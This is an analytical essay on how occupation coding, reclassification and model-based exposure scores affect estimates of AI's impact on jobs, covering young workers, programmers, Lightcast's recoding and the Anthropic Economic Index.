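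Another test does not need occupation codes for individual workers. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government records that give each worker's industry and age. They scored each industry's exposure to generative AI from its mix of occupations in May 2022 and kept the scores fixed, so later changes in occupation coding could not affect the result. By the end of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to older workers and other industries.

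Meng and Chen found a smaller gap of about 12% in the Current Population Survey (CPS). When they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the gap shrank to 2% and could have been due to chance. Because the CPS changed its occupation list in January 2020, they gave each old code in earlier records the average score of the new codes that replaced it, weighted by employment.

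A coding break is therefore unlikely to have created the gap, though the coding could account for part of its size. Whether AI caused the gap is a separate question. Meng and Chen found relative declines almost as large or larger after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, long before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the most exposed group's shortfall falls from 18 points to 9 after they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that there are legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused and how well the pattern represents the whole economy.

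### Programmers and software developers

In early 2025 several news outlets reported that the United States had fewer computer programmers than at any time since 1980. Fortune (2025) reported a 27.5% fall over two years, to about half the peak of more than 700,000 during the dot-com boom. Vice blamed chatbots but noted that the number of software developers, a separate category, had fallen by only 0.3% over the same period.

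According to *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), programmers made up 0.29% of US employment in 2022 and software developers 1.37%. Because developers are the much larger group, a 27.5% fall in programmer employment and a 0.3% fall in developer employment combine to a fall of about 5%.

The classification matters most for the comparison with 1980. The CPS has revised its occupation list about once a decade since then. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) points out that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began to count software engineers separately from programmers more than two decades ago. Some people classed as programmers under an older list would probably be classed as developers under the newer one, so the 1980 and 2025 figures don't cover the same kind of work. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a real shift, since jobs that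 consist only of writing code were shrinking long before AI.

A revision of the occupation list can't explain the two-year fall, because the CPS had adopted its new list in 2020. During the rollout, a faulty check that compared people's occupations with their education put some of them in the wrong occupations for seven months. BLS's *Corrections to Current Population Survey Estimates for January through July 2020* show that in January the error placed 92,000 too many people in office and administrative support and 83,000 too few in business and financial jobs. Computer and mathematical occupations were never off by more than 5,000, or 0.1%.

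New job titles could have moved people between the categories without any revision, for example if companies began to call their programmers "software developers" while the work stayed the same. By Crane and Soto's shares, the 27.5% fall in the number of programmers is about 120,000 people, so relabelling all of them would have added about 6% to the number of developers. Slashdot quotes the economist James Bessen's count of 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than in 2022. Relabelled programmers could be at most about 30% of that increase. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, attributes the growth to cheaper and better software, which raises demand for the people who make it.

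Slashdot's *Reclassification Is Making US Tech Job Losses Look Worse Than They Are* reports a calculation by Janco, a consultancy, that changes to BLS job categories removed over 111,000 IT positions from the figures for November and December 2024, which would be nine tenths of the year's apparent loss of 123,000. The calculation is Janco's own and covers IT jobs in general, not programmers specifically.

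Crane and Soto avoid having to separate programmers from developers by tracking a group of coding-intensive occupations that includes both, using occupation codes that other researchers had made consistent over time. They also estimate how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same share of coders in its workforce. After adjusting for this, they find that employment of coders is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. This effect is much smaller than the loss of a quarter of programmers.

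### Recoding the whole past

In 2025 Lightcast, a company that collects job adverts and online career profiles, replaced the program that assigns its UK occupation codes. Unlike most statistical offices, it also recoded all its past data with the new program. According to Lightcast's *Changes to UK SOC 2020 classification on UK job postings and profiles*, the adverts changed on 11 April and the profiles on 28 May. Between those dates, anyone who used the data to compare the number of vacancies in an occupation with the number of people working in it was comparing figures coded by two different programs.

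Recoding past adverts removes the jump that a new coder would cause, but it changes figures that people have already used. Suppose the old coder assigns 10,000 adverts a month to an occupation and the new one assigns 10,800. An analyst who downloads the whole series again sees no break, but one who saved the data up to December 2024 and adds only the new months sees a false rise of 8%. Researchers may also be unable to reproduce results they published from the old version. Lightcast told clients that they might want to rerun their analyses and promised a full report on the changes.

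Lightcast had already recoded its US data. Its *Changes to O*NET-SOC 2019 classification on US job postings* (2024) reports that the old coder was over 80% accurate and the new one close to 90%. If accuracy rose from 80% to 90%, at least one advert in ten must have received a different code. Architecture and engineering lost the most adverts, largely because the old coder had put maintenance workers there. Computer and mathematical occupations lost some project managers and gained some systems engineers, so the change also affected occupations that studies of AI track. A year later, the company recoded all the US data again, according to its *Changes to O*NET-SOC 2019 classification on US postings and profiles*.

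Using one coder throughout doesn't guarantee a correct trend either. Job adverts from 2015 use different words from those of 2025, and Lightcast says its new system is better at recognising new roles. If a coder finds 90% of the adverts for some new kind of job in 2025 but only 75% of those in 2015, the ratio of 2025 adverts to 2015 adverts looks 20% higher than it was. A test on recent adverts alone would miss this, so people would need to code a sample from each period.

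Lightcast could solve most of these problems by keeping the old codes alongside the new ones. Clients could then repeat an earlier analysis, and a comparability ratio for each occupation and year would show how much the recoding changed the counts. The same need will arise when the Office for National Statistics revises the UK's SOC 2020, which it plans to do between autumn 2026 and spring 2029. Respondents to its consultation asked for new groups for digital and AI jobs.

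### Reports that sort conversations into tasks

Some researchers replace predicted exposure with data on what people use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index reports which work tasks people bring to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A copy of Claude reads each conversation and picks the O*NET task that fits best. It also sorts conversations into five patterns of use, such as giving an instruction or checking one's own work, or chooses "none of the above". Two of the patterns count as automation and three as augmentation, meaning the AI assists a person.

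The index changed between editions. The data Brynjolfsson and colleagues took from the March 2025 release covered only Anthropic's consumer apps. The releases of September 2025, January 2026 and April 2026 also include use through the API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software. A rise in automation from the March 2025 data to the later releases could come from adding the companies' programs. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers also introduced a new measure of exposure. It counts a task only if GPT-4 rated it as one a language model could help with and enough people use Claude for it at work.

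To account for the change in coverage, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran their analysis separately on the March 2025 release and on the three later releases combined. An increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's automation score went with a 9.8% fall in young people's employment in the early data and an 8.4% fall in the later data, so this result holds. For the same age group, the link with augmentation changed from slightly positive to slightly negative, but neither estimate differs reliably from zero.

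Running the analysis twice can't separate a change in how people use Claude from a change in how Claude sorts conversations. The risk is unusual because Claude models are both the product and the tool that sorts the conversations. When Anthropic releases a new version, people may ask for different things, and if the new version also does the sorting, it may file the same request under a different task. Anthropic could measure the change in sorting by having both versions sort the same batch of conversations and publishing each version's count for each task.

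Figures from different companies are even harder to compare. More than a third of the Claude conversations in the index's first report concerned tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, nearly all of them programming. For ChatGPT, Crane and Soto cite a finding by Chatterji and colleagues that 4.2% of prompts were about programming. They suggest the gap arises because people use ChatGPT more for personal purposes, but that is unlikely to be the whole reason. Programming makes up perhaps 45% of work-related Claude use, and for it to make up the same share of work-related ChatGPT use, only about one ChatGPT prompt in eleven could be for work. The rest of the gap could come from differences in who uses each product or in how the conversations are sorted.

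### When two models make the same mistake

If one model codes people's jobs and a similar model scores occupations for exposure to AI, their errors may be correlated. Suppose exposed and other occupations have 1,000,000 workers each, and the coder puts too many people with vague job titles in office jobs. An update fixes this and moves 60,000 people out of the overfilled occupations, half into exposed occupations and half into others.

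If the scoring model's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model that assigns occupations, the overfilled occupations are split evenly between the exposed group and the rest. Each group then loses 30,000 people and gains 30,000, so neither total changes. But if the two models are similar, the scoring model may rate the overfilled occupations as highly exposed because of the same office-like descriptions. If 50,000 of the 60,000 people who move leave exposed occupations, and arrivals are still split evenly, measured employment in exposed occupations shrinks from 1,000,000 to 980,000 while employment in the others grows to 1,020,000. Exposed employment then appears to have fallen 4% behind.

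Models can also share an error because they are given the same text. Crane and Soto needed a programming score for software developers, which O*NET doesn't provide, so they had a model estimate it from the official task descriptions. The score was fairly low because those descriptions mention designing software and meeting clients more than writing code. Another model given the same descriptions could easily make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Crane and Soto checked what developers say they do and overrode the score.

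The same risk exists in the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, read ADP's descriptions of 7,514 job titles and rate how much each job relies on knowledge learned from books or from practice. ADP also used job descriptions to assign the occupation codes, so a misleading description could distort both the rating and the code. Meng and Chen warn that Anthropic's newer measure of exposure is not independent of GPT-4's scores, because it uses them to decide which tasks count. Getting the same result with both measures is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

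One test is to replace one of the models with a measure that can't share its errors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures of exposure, including one from 2018 and one from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 10% to 13% on all five. GPT-4's particular mistakes are therefore unlikely to have caused the pattern, although weaknesses in O*NET's descriptions can still affect both old and new measures.

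Researchers could test the coder by having people code a sample of workers from each year without seeing its answers, then comparing the share each method puts in exposed jobs. A difference that grows as exposed employment falls would reveal a false link. To explain the whole 19% gap, the coder would have to place about 5% of all young workers correctly in 2022 but wrongly by 2026. If people and the coder disagreed about exposure on 15% of records, an audit of 1,000 records from each of the two years would estimate the change in the difference between the two shares with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so it should detect a 5-point error.

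Much of the work would take even less time for ADP's data, because the codes come from a table of job titles. At a minute each, people could code all 7,514 titles in about 125 hours, then rerun the whole analysis with their codes. They would need a separate sample to check how ADP turns employers' wording into those titles. Only ADP and the researchers it works with could do this, because its records are confidential.
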